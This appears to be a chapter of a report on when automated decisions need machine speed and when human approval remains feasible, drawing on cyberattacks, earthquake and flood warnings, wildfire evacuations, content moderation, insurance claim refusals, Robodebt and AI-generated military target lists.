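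Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand their access to another group. Mandiant found that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so the hand-off needs no further work. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9% of investigations involved a hand-off. In one of these, defenders had about 70 minutes before the second group started working on the network by hand.

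### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers.

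At the initial rate, one infected computer becomes 75,000, roughly the number the researchers counted, after about 16 doublings:

log₂ 75,000 × 8.5 s ≈ 138 s

The real outbreak took longer because the worm's traffic clogged the network. Still, an operator who spent the first minute working out what was happening would have faced about 130 times as many infected computers by the end of that minute.

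*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) explains why Slammer spread so fast. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for each computer to reply before sending itself. Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red infections doubled every 37 minutes. At that rate, reaching 75,000 computers would have taken about ten hours, enough time for people to intervene.

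People responded quickly to Slammer, and many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour. This relieved their networks, but the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable computer. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm* concluded that only a widespread automatic shutdown could have stopped it.

Automatic blocking would have been unusually safe against Slammer because the worm used a network port that carried little essential traffic. If it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Once the outbreak began, only a machine could have stopped it in time, but people could have prevented it by installing a patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier.

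### Floods of traffic

Machines already handle most of the response to flooding attacks, in which an attacker uses many computers to overwhelm a website with traffic. In May 2025 the network company Cloudflare blocked a flood that delivered 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds. Its software recognised the pattern and discarded the matching traffic without human intervention.

A prepared operator might have approved a block within 45 seconds, but the website could have been unreachable for most of the attack. The attacker can also change the pattern and force the operator to start again. The website usually recovers once the flood stops, so a late response causes some downtime but seldom permanent damage. Speed is still a good reason to automate this loop, but it was a stronger reason with Slammer because its victims stayed infected.

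### Which defensive actions are urgent

Defenders have other actions available, most of which can wait longer.

| Action | Usually due within | Harm if it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Block a flood or worm | Seconds | Some genuine users can't connect |
| Isolate one computer | Seconds to minutes | One employee can't work for a while |
| Suspend an account | Seconds to minutes | Its owner can't log in |
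| Take a service offline | Minutes to hours | All its users lose access |
| Install an emergency patch | Hours to days | A faulty patch may break working systems |
| Notify regulators and customers | Days | People worry needlessly |
| Name the attacker | Weeks to months | An innocent party takes the blame |

The law sets some of the slower deadlines. European organisations generally have 72 hours to tell a regulator about a leak of personal data, and companies listed in the United States must disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material. There is seldom a deadline for naming the attacker. The U.S. government publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry worm in December 2017, seven months after the attack.

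Isolating a computer is the most contested case. The industry has long used a benchmark of one minute to detect a threat, ten to investigate it and 60 to remedy it. Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* compares the 60 minutes with the average breakout time of 29 minutes and describes manual intervention as effectively obsolete in some cases. But an analyst can isolate the computer before the full repair. An analyst who meets the first two targets and takes another minute to isolate the computer finishes in 12 minutes, 17 minutes before the average breakout.

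Some intruders break out much faster than the average, though. If breakout times followed a log-normal curve with a mean of 29 minutes and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale, about 35% of intruders would break out within those 12 minutes. Automatic isolation is therefore reasonable for an ordinary laptop when the evidence is strong, since isolating it by mistake does little harm compared with missing an intruder. It is harder to justify for a server that holds a hospital's patient records, because disconnecting it could harm patients.

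### Unread alerts and empty desks

Deciding what to do accounts for little of the time that victims of network intrusions lose. In the Irish case, antivirus software on the first infected computer detected two tools on 31 March 2021 that ransomware groups often use. The health service had set the software to report such tools without blocking them, and nobody followed up. The criminals encrypted its systems 44 days later. The day before the encryption, the antivirus supplier told staff about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and they responded by restarting servers. The health service needed someone to investigate the alerts, and a person who started on 31 March could have taken a week and still finished well before the encryption.

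Many victims have no alert to act on. Sophos often found that logs (records of network activity) were missing, in some cases because firewalls kept them for only a week or a day. Kutscher reports that 52% of the organisations Mandiant investigated found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves, while the rest learned of it from someone else. According to Help Net Security, intruders went unnoticed for about nine days in the first group and 25 in the second. Faster decisions wouldn't have shortened either period much.

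Attackers also favour times when few people are working. Sophos found that they launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, on the nights and weekends that make up 70% of the week. A better sign of deliberate timing is that 37% of attacks of all kinds began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with the 17% expected by chance.

If an alert arrives at 11 p.m. and an analyst spends ten minutes on it at 8 the next morning, the analyst's work accounts for about 2% of the delay. Staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, which a small company may not be able to afford. It can instead pay for an outside monitoring service, or let software isolate suspicious computers overnight and have an analyst check them in the morning. The company would be using the software as much to save on staff as to meet a deadline.

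Approval can add further delay. An analyst who has to find a manager at 3 a.m. before disconnecting a server may spend longer getting permission than investigating. The organisation can remove that delay by agreeing in advance which machines the analyst on duty may disconnect without asking.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its software on Windows computers around the world new rules for detecting recently observed methods of attack. An error in the update made the computers crash, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft, or more than 100,000 a minute.

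Repairs took much longer because technicians had to start many of the computers by hand in a special mode and delete the faulty file. Computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. By CrowdStrike's count, about 97% of its Windows software was running again after six days and 99% after ten. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike had not tried the update on a small group of customers' computers first. If it had sent the update to 1% of the computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 of them would have crashed. The other customers would have received the new rules an hour later, which would probably have done them little harm, since no worm was doubling every few seconds. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates. Its software may need to act on a single computer within seconds,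 but that doesn't mean the company has to change the rules on millions of computers at once.

### The PHP fixes of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in (The PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026).

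| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A security audit brings one of the flaws to light |
| August 2026 | A review by AI companies draws serious attention to both |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | Scheduled release of the fixes |
| 22 October, 00:30 UTC | Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, completes its emergency maintenance |

Deliberation caused much of the delay before the release. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the security team worked by consensus and feared choosing a fix that would break other software. Few developers knew the relevant code well, and nobody yet knew how to use the first flaw to take over a server. Work on that flaw stopped and restarted for months.

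After the release, the delays were more mundane. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), website operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. An up-to-date list of the software on each server would have saved them some of that time.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, and others limited access while they updated. These measures were quick and reversible, and they gave staff time for the slower work of updating because attackers can't exploit a server they can't reach. Some site owners hoped to stay online by switching off certain kinds of upload, but a PHP developer quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) warned that only the update would fix the problem.

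Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted, which is still in dispute. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity by attackers soon after the release. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, saw no initial wave of successful mass attacks. He credits the maintainers with giving the largest hosting companies fixes in advance, and notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. The shutdowns may also have helped prevent a disaster, so the lack of one doesn't show that they were unnecessary.

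Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch existed, compared with 63 days after it in 2018. Sophos found a median of 322 days between the patch and the attack, based on only 52 attacks it could trace to a known flaw, two-thirds of which involved the same firewall flaw. The figures probably differ because Mandiant's concerns the first known attack on anyone, while Sophos' concerns attacks on its own customers. Faster patching can't protect the first victims of an unknown flaw, but it could help against attacks that come months after the patch.

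### Whether AI has closed the window

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that human review has become too slow for parts of cyber defence. Its author cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028. The author argues that if an attacker's AI can exploit a flaw within minutes, a defender who has a person review every repair will lose.

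Companies that investigate intrusions have been more sceptical. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Sophos' investigators verified only one case of an attacker using generative AI, a fake video that its target reported promptly. They thought attackers were still mostly using familiar tools against organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

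Those findings are good evidence about 2025 but not about late 2026, because AI models have improved a great deal since then. The PHP case shows some of the effect. Whittaker describes how researchers used AI to build working attacks from flaws that experts had left unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Even in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work.

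Removing human review would save less time than the opinion piece implies. If a repair takes a day to reach every server and a person needs 20 minutes to review it, skipping the review saves little more than 1% of the total time and increases the risk of another faulty update. AI could save more time by finding the affected servers and testing the repair. Once those steps are faster, the review might become the main delay.

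A general-purpose AI model that needs a minute to read an alert and check the evidence is fast enough to respond to a 29-minute breakout, but a 27-second breakout requires fixed logic. A hospital could let the model isolate laptops by itself, because an analyst can reconnect one within minutes, but still require a person's approval before the model disconnects patient records.

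## Disaster and emergency response

An earthquake warning arrives at most about a minute before the shaking, so machines send it and often act on it without human approval. Floods and wildfires usually allow much more time, but officials can use it up before they give the public a clear instruction.

### Earthquake early warning

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. P waves travel at about 6 kilometres per second and do little damage, while the more destructive S waves travel at about 3.5. Seismometers near the epicentre pick up the P waves. A computer then estimates the earthquake's location and size and sends an alert, which travels far faster than either wave. For a place d kilometres from the epicentre, the warning time in seconds is roughly:

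warning time = d / 3.5 − detection time − delivery time

Suppose a system detects an earthquake 6 seconds after it starts, and the alert then takes one second to reach a machine or five to reach a phone.

| Distance | S waves arrive after | Warning for a machine | Warning on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 6 s | None | None |
| 50 km | 14 s | 7 s | 3 s |
| 100 km | 29 s | 22 s | 18 s |
| 200 km | 57 s | 50 s | 46 s |

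Within about 25 kilometres of the epicentre, where the shaking is usually strongest, even a machine gets no warning.

ShakeAlert provides earthquake early warnings for the U.S. West Coast. Phone apps generally deliver alerts in less than five seconds, according to *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* (Rowan, 2025). *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off northern California in December 2024, the longest possible warning before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds.

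Very large earthquakes are harder to judge because they can keep growing after the first alert. In March 2011 Japan's system warned people near the Tōhoku coast within seconds, but it underestimated the earthquake and sent no public warning to Tokyo, which also shook strongly.

An alert from ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system run by USGS, can automatically stop trains, lifts and cranes, close pipeline valves, and open fire-station doors before they jam, according to the agency's *ShakeAlert®—Communication, Education, Outreach and Technical Engagement Strategic Vision*. Cal OES (2022), California's emergency agency, describes how the Los Angeles commuter railway Metrolink connected the alerts to its automatic braking system, although drivers could have slowed the trains by hand. The system now covers all of Metrolink's lines, according to Mass Transit's *Metrolink completes full deployment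 of early earthquake warning system*.

A delay of a few seconds in braking makes a large difference to a train. Suppose a train is travelling at 35 metres per second and slows by 1 metre per second for every second of braking. With 22 seconds of warning, automatic braking cuts its speed to 13 metres per second, which removes 86% of its kinetic energy. A driver who takes five seconds to notice the alert and brake removes 74%. With seven seconds of warning, automatic braking removes 36% and the driver removes 11%.

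On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS (2026) attributes the error to a combination of technical problems. People hundreds of miles away received phone alerts telling them to drop and hold on, according to Graff (2025), and USGS removed the earthquake from its website moments later. False activations do fairly little harm here because a needless stop delays a train by only a few minutes, though frequent ones could lead people to ignore the alerts. Waiting for more data would prevent some errors, but each extra second adds 3.5 kilometres to the radius of the zone that gets no warning.

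### The Texas floods of July 2025

Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River in Kerr County, Texas, rose more than 27 feet in about two hours. Floods killed at least 135 people across central Texas that day, most of them in Kerr County. The times below come mainly from two reports, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) and the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026).

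| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The National Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones |
| About 3:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt, and the director of Camp Mystic starts to evacuate cabins |
| 3:39–3:43 | Forecasters try to call the county's emergency coordinator and sheriff's office, without success |
| 4:22 | A volunteer fire chief asks the county to send its own alert |
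| 4:23 | A sergeant approves it |
| 4:40 or 5:01 | The county sends it |
| 5:10 | The last reading at Hunt, 37.5 feet |

The warning gave people at Hunt 106 minutes' notice. Downstream in Kerrville, the first phone warning came 26 minutes before flood stage, short of the Weather Service's 65-minute goal. Forecasters had no gauge above Hunt on the river's south fork, and readings from the gauge at Hunt arrived every 15 minutes, after a delay of six or seven minutes. At its average rate that morning, the river could rise more than four feet before forecasters received a new reading.

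Kerr County's two senior emergency officials were asleep early on July 4, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported from a legislative hearing. A sergeant approved the emergency alert within a minute, but the two dispatchers on duty were handling all the emergency calls and didn't send it right away. Witnesses said it went out at 5:01 a.m., according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025). County records that The Texas Tribune later obtained show that it went out at 4:40 a.m. and reached 1,113 people. In neighbouring Kendall County, the emergency coordinator had been up since midnight watching the weather.

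Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp upstream of Hunt, lost 25 campers, two counsellors and its director. The director was awake and monitoring the rain. At about 2:30, two teenage counsellors ran through the storm to tell him that water was entering their cabins. He thought it was runoff from the hill behind the cabins and told the counsellors to put down towels.

Half an hour later, he decided to evacuate, and he and two other men began driving the girls out a few cabins at a time. The water on the road was about an inch deep, and the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees concluded that every camper could still have walked the short distance to higher ground. Nobody used the camp's loudspeakers. At least 39 adults who could have helped had no assigned role, and the written plan told campers to stay in their cabins during a flood.

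The camp could have decided years earlier to move everyone uphill whenever a flash flood warning arrived. The Weather Service stopped issuing these warnings for whole counties in October 2007. From then until July 2025, only two covered the camp during its summer season, so the rule would have made people walk uphill in the rain unnecessarily at most twice in almost 18 years.

### The Valencia floods of October 2024

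On 29 October 2024, floods in the Spanish province of Valencia killed more than 220 people. Spain's weather agency had issued a red warning, its highest level, at 07:36 that morning, according to a chronology from the environment ministry (MITECO, 2024). The regional government didn't send an alert to phones until 20:11.

The emergency committee began meeting at 17:00. Ara's *The technician who validated the DANA alert* reports the technician's testimony that he did not hear of plans to send the alert until 18:36, as the Poio ravine was starting to overflow. (DANA is the Spanish term for this kind of storm.) Officials spent the next 95 minutes deciding whom to warn and what to tell them. According to testimony relayed by Ara, calls from mayors showed that the alert had to cover a larger area, which delayed it further. Ara's *The DANA judge* reports that Salomé Pradas, the regional minister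 in charge, could not reach the region's president between 18:30 and 19:43.

Safe Communities Portugal's *Spain/Floods*, citing the judicial investigation, reports that most of the victims disappeared between 19:00 and 20:00. Many were in garages or on ground floors. The first alert told people to avoid travelling, and only a second message, at 20:57, told them to stay at home and move higher. The judge thinks it was wrong to tell people on ground floors and in garages to stay indoors, according to *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026).

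Moving to safety could have been the quickest step, since many victims only needed to climb a flight of stairs. Fire engines could no longer reach victims once water filled the streets, the judge noted in a ruling covered by The Olive Press (2025). She believes an alert at 17:20 could have been fully effective, according to inspain.news' *Valencia flood inquiry report raises fresh questions over what officials knew*.

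Regional officials blame poor information. The river authority sent them no email about the Poio ravine between 16:13 and 18:43, while its flow was rising enormously. Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025) reports that the judge holds that the weather and river agencies provided enough information, and that the river data were available online throughout. The investigating judge's findings are not a verdict. Even if the officials are right about the missing emails, they took nearly an hour and a half after the 18:43 message to send the alert.

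The same alert system could work much faster, as it did in September 2025, when nobody in the government needed persuading to use it. The region sent an alert shortly after a red warning and before the storm arrived, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025).

### The Eaton fire

The Eaton fire started in the hills above Los Angeles at 6:18 p.m. on 7 January 2025, in extremely strong winds. Within about an hour, officials ordered people to leave the areas nearest the fire. LAist reported that all but one of the 19 people killed died farther west, beyond Lake Avenue in Altadena.

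According to a timeline Los Angeles County published from an outside review by the consulting firm McChrystal Group, firefighters radioed at 2:18 a.m. that the fire was moving west along the foothills. Commanders decided on new evacuation orders about 42 minutes later, at around 3:00, and the emergency office sent them at 3:25, after about another 25 minutes.

Whether commanders should have known sooner is disputed. The wind had grounded all aircraft by 6:45 p.m., so commanders depended on reports from crews working in smoke and darkness. The first confirmed house fire west of Lake Avenue was at 12:55 a.m., but satellite images suggest the main fire didn't cross the avenue until after 5:00 a.m. A state-commissioned report concluded that the fire had turned towards west Altadena earlier than officials believed, according to FSRI's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before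 Official Accounts* (2025).

Firefighters also recalled asking before midnight for a much wider evacuation. McChrystal Group's *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) found that the firefighters' text messages mentioned only two zones, both already under evacuation orders. A second review, which the fire department commissioned, found no failure to issue timely orders. That conclusion is generous, because houses west of the avenue had been burning for two and a half hours when the order went out. However, sensing was a real problem in Altadena, unlike at Camp Mystic.

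Moving people took longer still. The sheriff's department had more deputies than vehicles, fallen trees blocked roads, and some older residents never saw the alerts. Others stayed to defend their homes with garden hoses or trusted social media posts that the fire was moving east. City buses worked well for care homes, where staff could gather many residents in one place.

### The Hawaii false alert

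At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert warning of an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an unannounced drill for a real attack. He clicked yes when prompted to confirm the alert, and the system didn't require a second person's approval.

The governor knew by 8:09 that there was no missile. At 8:13 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already received it. Staff posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The governor posted his own at 8:24, and later admitted that he had forgotten his Twitter password. Phones received a correction at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

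The U.S. Federal Communications Commission found that Hawaii's emergency management agency had no prepared message for a false alarm. Its staff had to write one and work out whether they were allowed to send it over the same system. A missile takes about 20 minutes to fly from North Korea to Hawaii, so the correction came after a real missile would have landed. The agency has since prepared a correction in advance and requires two people to send an alert.

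### Testing the coordination claim

Emergency planners often argue that coordination limits disaster response more than reaction speed does. The delays before these four messages largely support this view.

| Message | Delay measured from | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kerr County's own alert | Weather Service warning | 206 or 227 min |
| Valencia's phone alert | First reported discussion of sending it | 95 min |
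| Order to leave west Altadena | Radio report of fire moving west | 67 min |
| Hawaii's correction | Governor learning of the error | 36 min |

Ten minutes of careful thought would account for 4% to 28% of these delays. Officials spent much of the rest asleep, trying to reach each other, or settling details they could have settled beforehand.

Incompatible radios have caused similar failures. About 20 minutes before the World Trade Center's North Tower fell on 11 September 2001, a police helicopter pilot warned that it would not stand much longer. Firefighters inside used different radios and could not hear him. Grid operators also struggled to reach power stations by telephone while restoring power after the Iberian blackout.

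The public also takes time to respond to a warning. In a 1990 research review, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen found that people seldom act on the first message they receive, and look for confirmation from neighbours, relatives or another official source. A message that names the danger, the place and what to do shortens this search, so people may act sooner on a clear alert than on a vague one sent a few minutes earlier.

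Automation can still remove some of these delays. Texas lawmakers showed interest in alerts that go out automatically when a river rises, which would not depend on a county official being awake. This is a good reason to automate, but a second official on night duty would solve the same problem. Even an automatic alert may not reach people or wake them. The Weather Service's 1:14 warning reached phones without any local official's approval, but most of Camp Mystic's adults slept through it, and the campers had no phones.

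### Where minutes matter

The coordination argument doesn't fit every emergency. American fire-service standards allow roughly 15 seconds to answer an emergency call, 60 seconds to process it, 60 seconds for a medical crew to set off, and four minutes to drive there, a little over six minutes in total. In the Dutch study of cardiac arrest, each minute's delay in giving a shock lowered survival by about 6%. At that rate, if 20 patients in 100 survive, saving one minute would let about one more live.

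Dispatchers can shorten the wait for help partly by sending someone closer, which requires fast coordination. In a Stockholm trial published in 2015, a phone system alerted trained volunteers near a suspected cardiac arrest. Bystanders gave CPR in 62% of cases when the system sent volunteers and 48% when it did not. Swedish researchers later sent drones carrying defibrillators, which arrived before the ambulance in 37 of 55 cases, by a median of just over three minutes.

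AI has helped with some of these tasks, but faster detection doesn't always improve the response. Researchers in Copenhagen tested software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised 84% of cases, compared with 73% for dispatchers, and did so about ten seconds sooner. But in a randomised trial on live calls, published in 2021, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised cardiac arrest only slightly more often than those who didn't, and the difference could be due to chance. Some American call centres use AI more simply, to answer non-emergency calls. That could help when two dispatchers have to answer a whole county's calls, because their problem is the number of decisions they have to make.

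Cameras have more clearly saved time in fire detection. California's firefighters began using AI in 2023 to search images from a network of more than 1,000 mountain cameras for smoke. In the first two months, it spotted 77 fires before anyone called to report them. In December 2024 it detected a fire in Orange County at about 2 a.m., and crews kept it to a quarter of an acre. People still check the images and decide what to send, which takes little time compared with the hours a fire might otherwise burn unseen.

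Better forecasting can add days of warning. In 2024 Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their AI model predicted extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system identified them on the day. The gain was largest in places with few river gauges. Flash floods are harder to predict because they depend on exactly where a storm stalls, but even one more hour of warning would have more than tripled the warning time in Kerrville.

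## Decisions automated because of their number and cost

Kerr County's two dispatchers were late with the flood alert because they had too many calls to answer, although sending it would have taken only a moment. Large companies and governments face this kind of overload every day. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one:

1,000,000 × 30 s = 30,000,000 s ≈ 8,300 hours of work a day

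If each employee checks posts for seven hours a day, the website needs about 1,200 people on duty each day and nearly 1,700 on the payroll to cover weekends. At $20 an hour, they cost about $61 million a year. Yet hardly any post would do harm if it waited an hour to be checked.

When there are too few staff, a high volume of decisions can look like slow decision-making. If the website hires enough people to review only 900,000 of its million daily posts, the backlog grows by 100,000 a day. After a month it reaches 3 million, and a new post waits more than three days for a review that takes 30 seconds.

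A decision needs machine speed if a person would be too slow even with free and plentiful staff. This is true of responding to a short circuit on a power line, but not of the website's decisions. Automating those can still be reasonable because staff are never free, but the reason is cost, and people can disagree about how much checking is worth paying for.

### Content moderation

Paul Barrett of New York University reported in 2020 that about 15,000 people reviewed some 3 million items a day for Facebook. Each person therefore reviewed about 200 items a day, spending about two minutes on each. Facebook's chief executive had acknowledged that reviewers decided wrongly in more than one case in ten, or about 300,000 mistakes a day at that volume.

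When the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home in spring 2020, YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. Removals roughly doubled, to more than 11 million in three months. The share of appeals that succeeded also doubled, from about 25% to 50%. YouTube had chosen to accept more wrongful removals so that fewer harmful videos stayed up. Few people appeal, so these figures don't give the overall error rate, but they suggest that the reviewers had been preventing many mistakes.

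Some moderation is urgent. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook for 17 minutes. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began. Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of them during upload. But with unlimited free staff, Facebook could have had someone watching the broadcast who stopped it within a minute or so. Other staff could have checked each upload before it appeared, if users accepted a short wait. Facebook needed software mainly because nobody could afford that many staff, and software is good at recognising copies of a known video.

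### Card payments

Fraud checks on card payments are different because people could not do them fast enough, even with unlimited unpaid staff. A shopper will wait only a few seconds at the till, and that time also has to cover reading the card and exchanging messages with the bank, so the fraud check gets only a fraction of a second. Mastercard announced in 2024 that its newest system scored a payment in under 50 milliseconds.

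The deadline still depends on how long shoppers will wait. In the early 1970s, shop assistants phoned for approval of large purchases, which could take several minutes. An online shop that ships orders the next day can have an employee check suspicious ones first, and many shops do.

Fast checks also decline many genuine payments. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the software catches 80% of the frauds but also declines 0.5% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it correctly declines 800 and wrongly declines about 5,000, so only 14% of the declined payments are frauds. Banks can reduce the harm by texting customers to ask whether a declined payment is genuine. This requires human approval, from the person who knows the answer, for only about 6,000 of the million payments.

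### Refused medical claims

An insurer that reviews a bill after treatment does not need to decide within seconds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one that Cigna accepted for the procedure. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

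The refusals took about 100 hours, at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors and was "not efficient".

The system sped up existing refusals, and it also made it profitable to refuse claims too small to justify paying a doctor to examine them. An ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. The saving was about $135 a claim, less than the cost of an ordinary review.

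The Cigna Group's reply, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, describes simple code-matching, without AI, for about 50 low-cost procedures. Cigna reports that the process pays 94% of claims automatically, that most patients owe nothing extra after a refusal, and that the savings go to the employers and others who fund the health plans. If the 94% also holds for those two months, the 300,000 refusals came from about 5 million claims. Paying the other 4.7 million automatically saved much work and harmed no patient. Cigna could have kept the automatic payments and had doctors read the files for the remaining 6%.

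It is unclear how many of the refusals were wrong. One patient, a doctor, appealed over a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found it justified. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would go undetected. About 80% of appealed refusals in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica later reported on. But those refusals came from a different process, which takes place before treatment, and people probably appeal the strongest cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how many batch refusals were wrong.

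A judge allowed part of a class action over Cigna's system to proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in August, when they filed a joint stipulation with the US District Court, Eastern District of California (2026).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, had even less need for speed. The government initially looked for overpaid benefits in financial years that had ended two to four years earlier. It compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office.

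The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes a November 2014 internal email that explains the motive for automation. The agency received about 260,000 mismatches a year but had staff to review only about 30,000. Checking them all by hand would have taken nearly nine times as many people. Another official replied that savings would probably approach A$1 billion over four years.

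Under the old process, staff checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt instead sent the person a letter or online notice. If the person didn't explain the mismatch, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, often a whole year. But the law required the agency to use what people had actually earned each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the software counts A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits.

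*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints much of the overview from a Royal Commission (a public inquiry) that published its findings in July 2023. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have foreseen that most cases would end in income averaging. They also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Silence counted as consent, as it does with a drone that fires when its operator doesn't answer, and many people may never have seen what they were being asked.

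The Robodebt scheme went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week. The gain was in the number of reviews, since nobody needed any one of these old debts settled sooner, though the minister responsible praised "faster and more effective review systems" in a press release quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million of it. The judge noted many documented deaths connected with the debts, and in June 2026 he approved A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. The government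 had expected to save A$1.7 billion from the package of measures that included Robodebt.

The rule itself was also at fault. Government advisers had warned in 2014 that averaging incomes didn't accord with the law, and staff who averaged them by hand would have reached the same wrong answers. But at the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people, and complaints would probably have stopped them long before. Staff who phoned employers would also have found the real figures. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to challenge automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them.

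### Machine-generated target lists

Ground targets often allow much more time for a decision than an incoming missile, which gives a crew only seconds. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, with little human oversight. IMEMC quotes the main figures from his article. The system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

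If those figures are right, checking the whole list took about 200 hours of work, and about 3,700 of the people on it didn't belong there. Spending an hour on each person would have taken 37,000 hours, or 37 days for a hundred officers working ten hours a day, which is far less time than the war lasted.

Some strikes on ground targets have a deadline, such as a strike on a crew preparing to launch a rocket. Abraham's sources also described software that alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. The strike then had a deadline because he might leave again, but the officers could have checked who he was days earlier, while they waited for him to come home.

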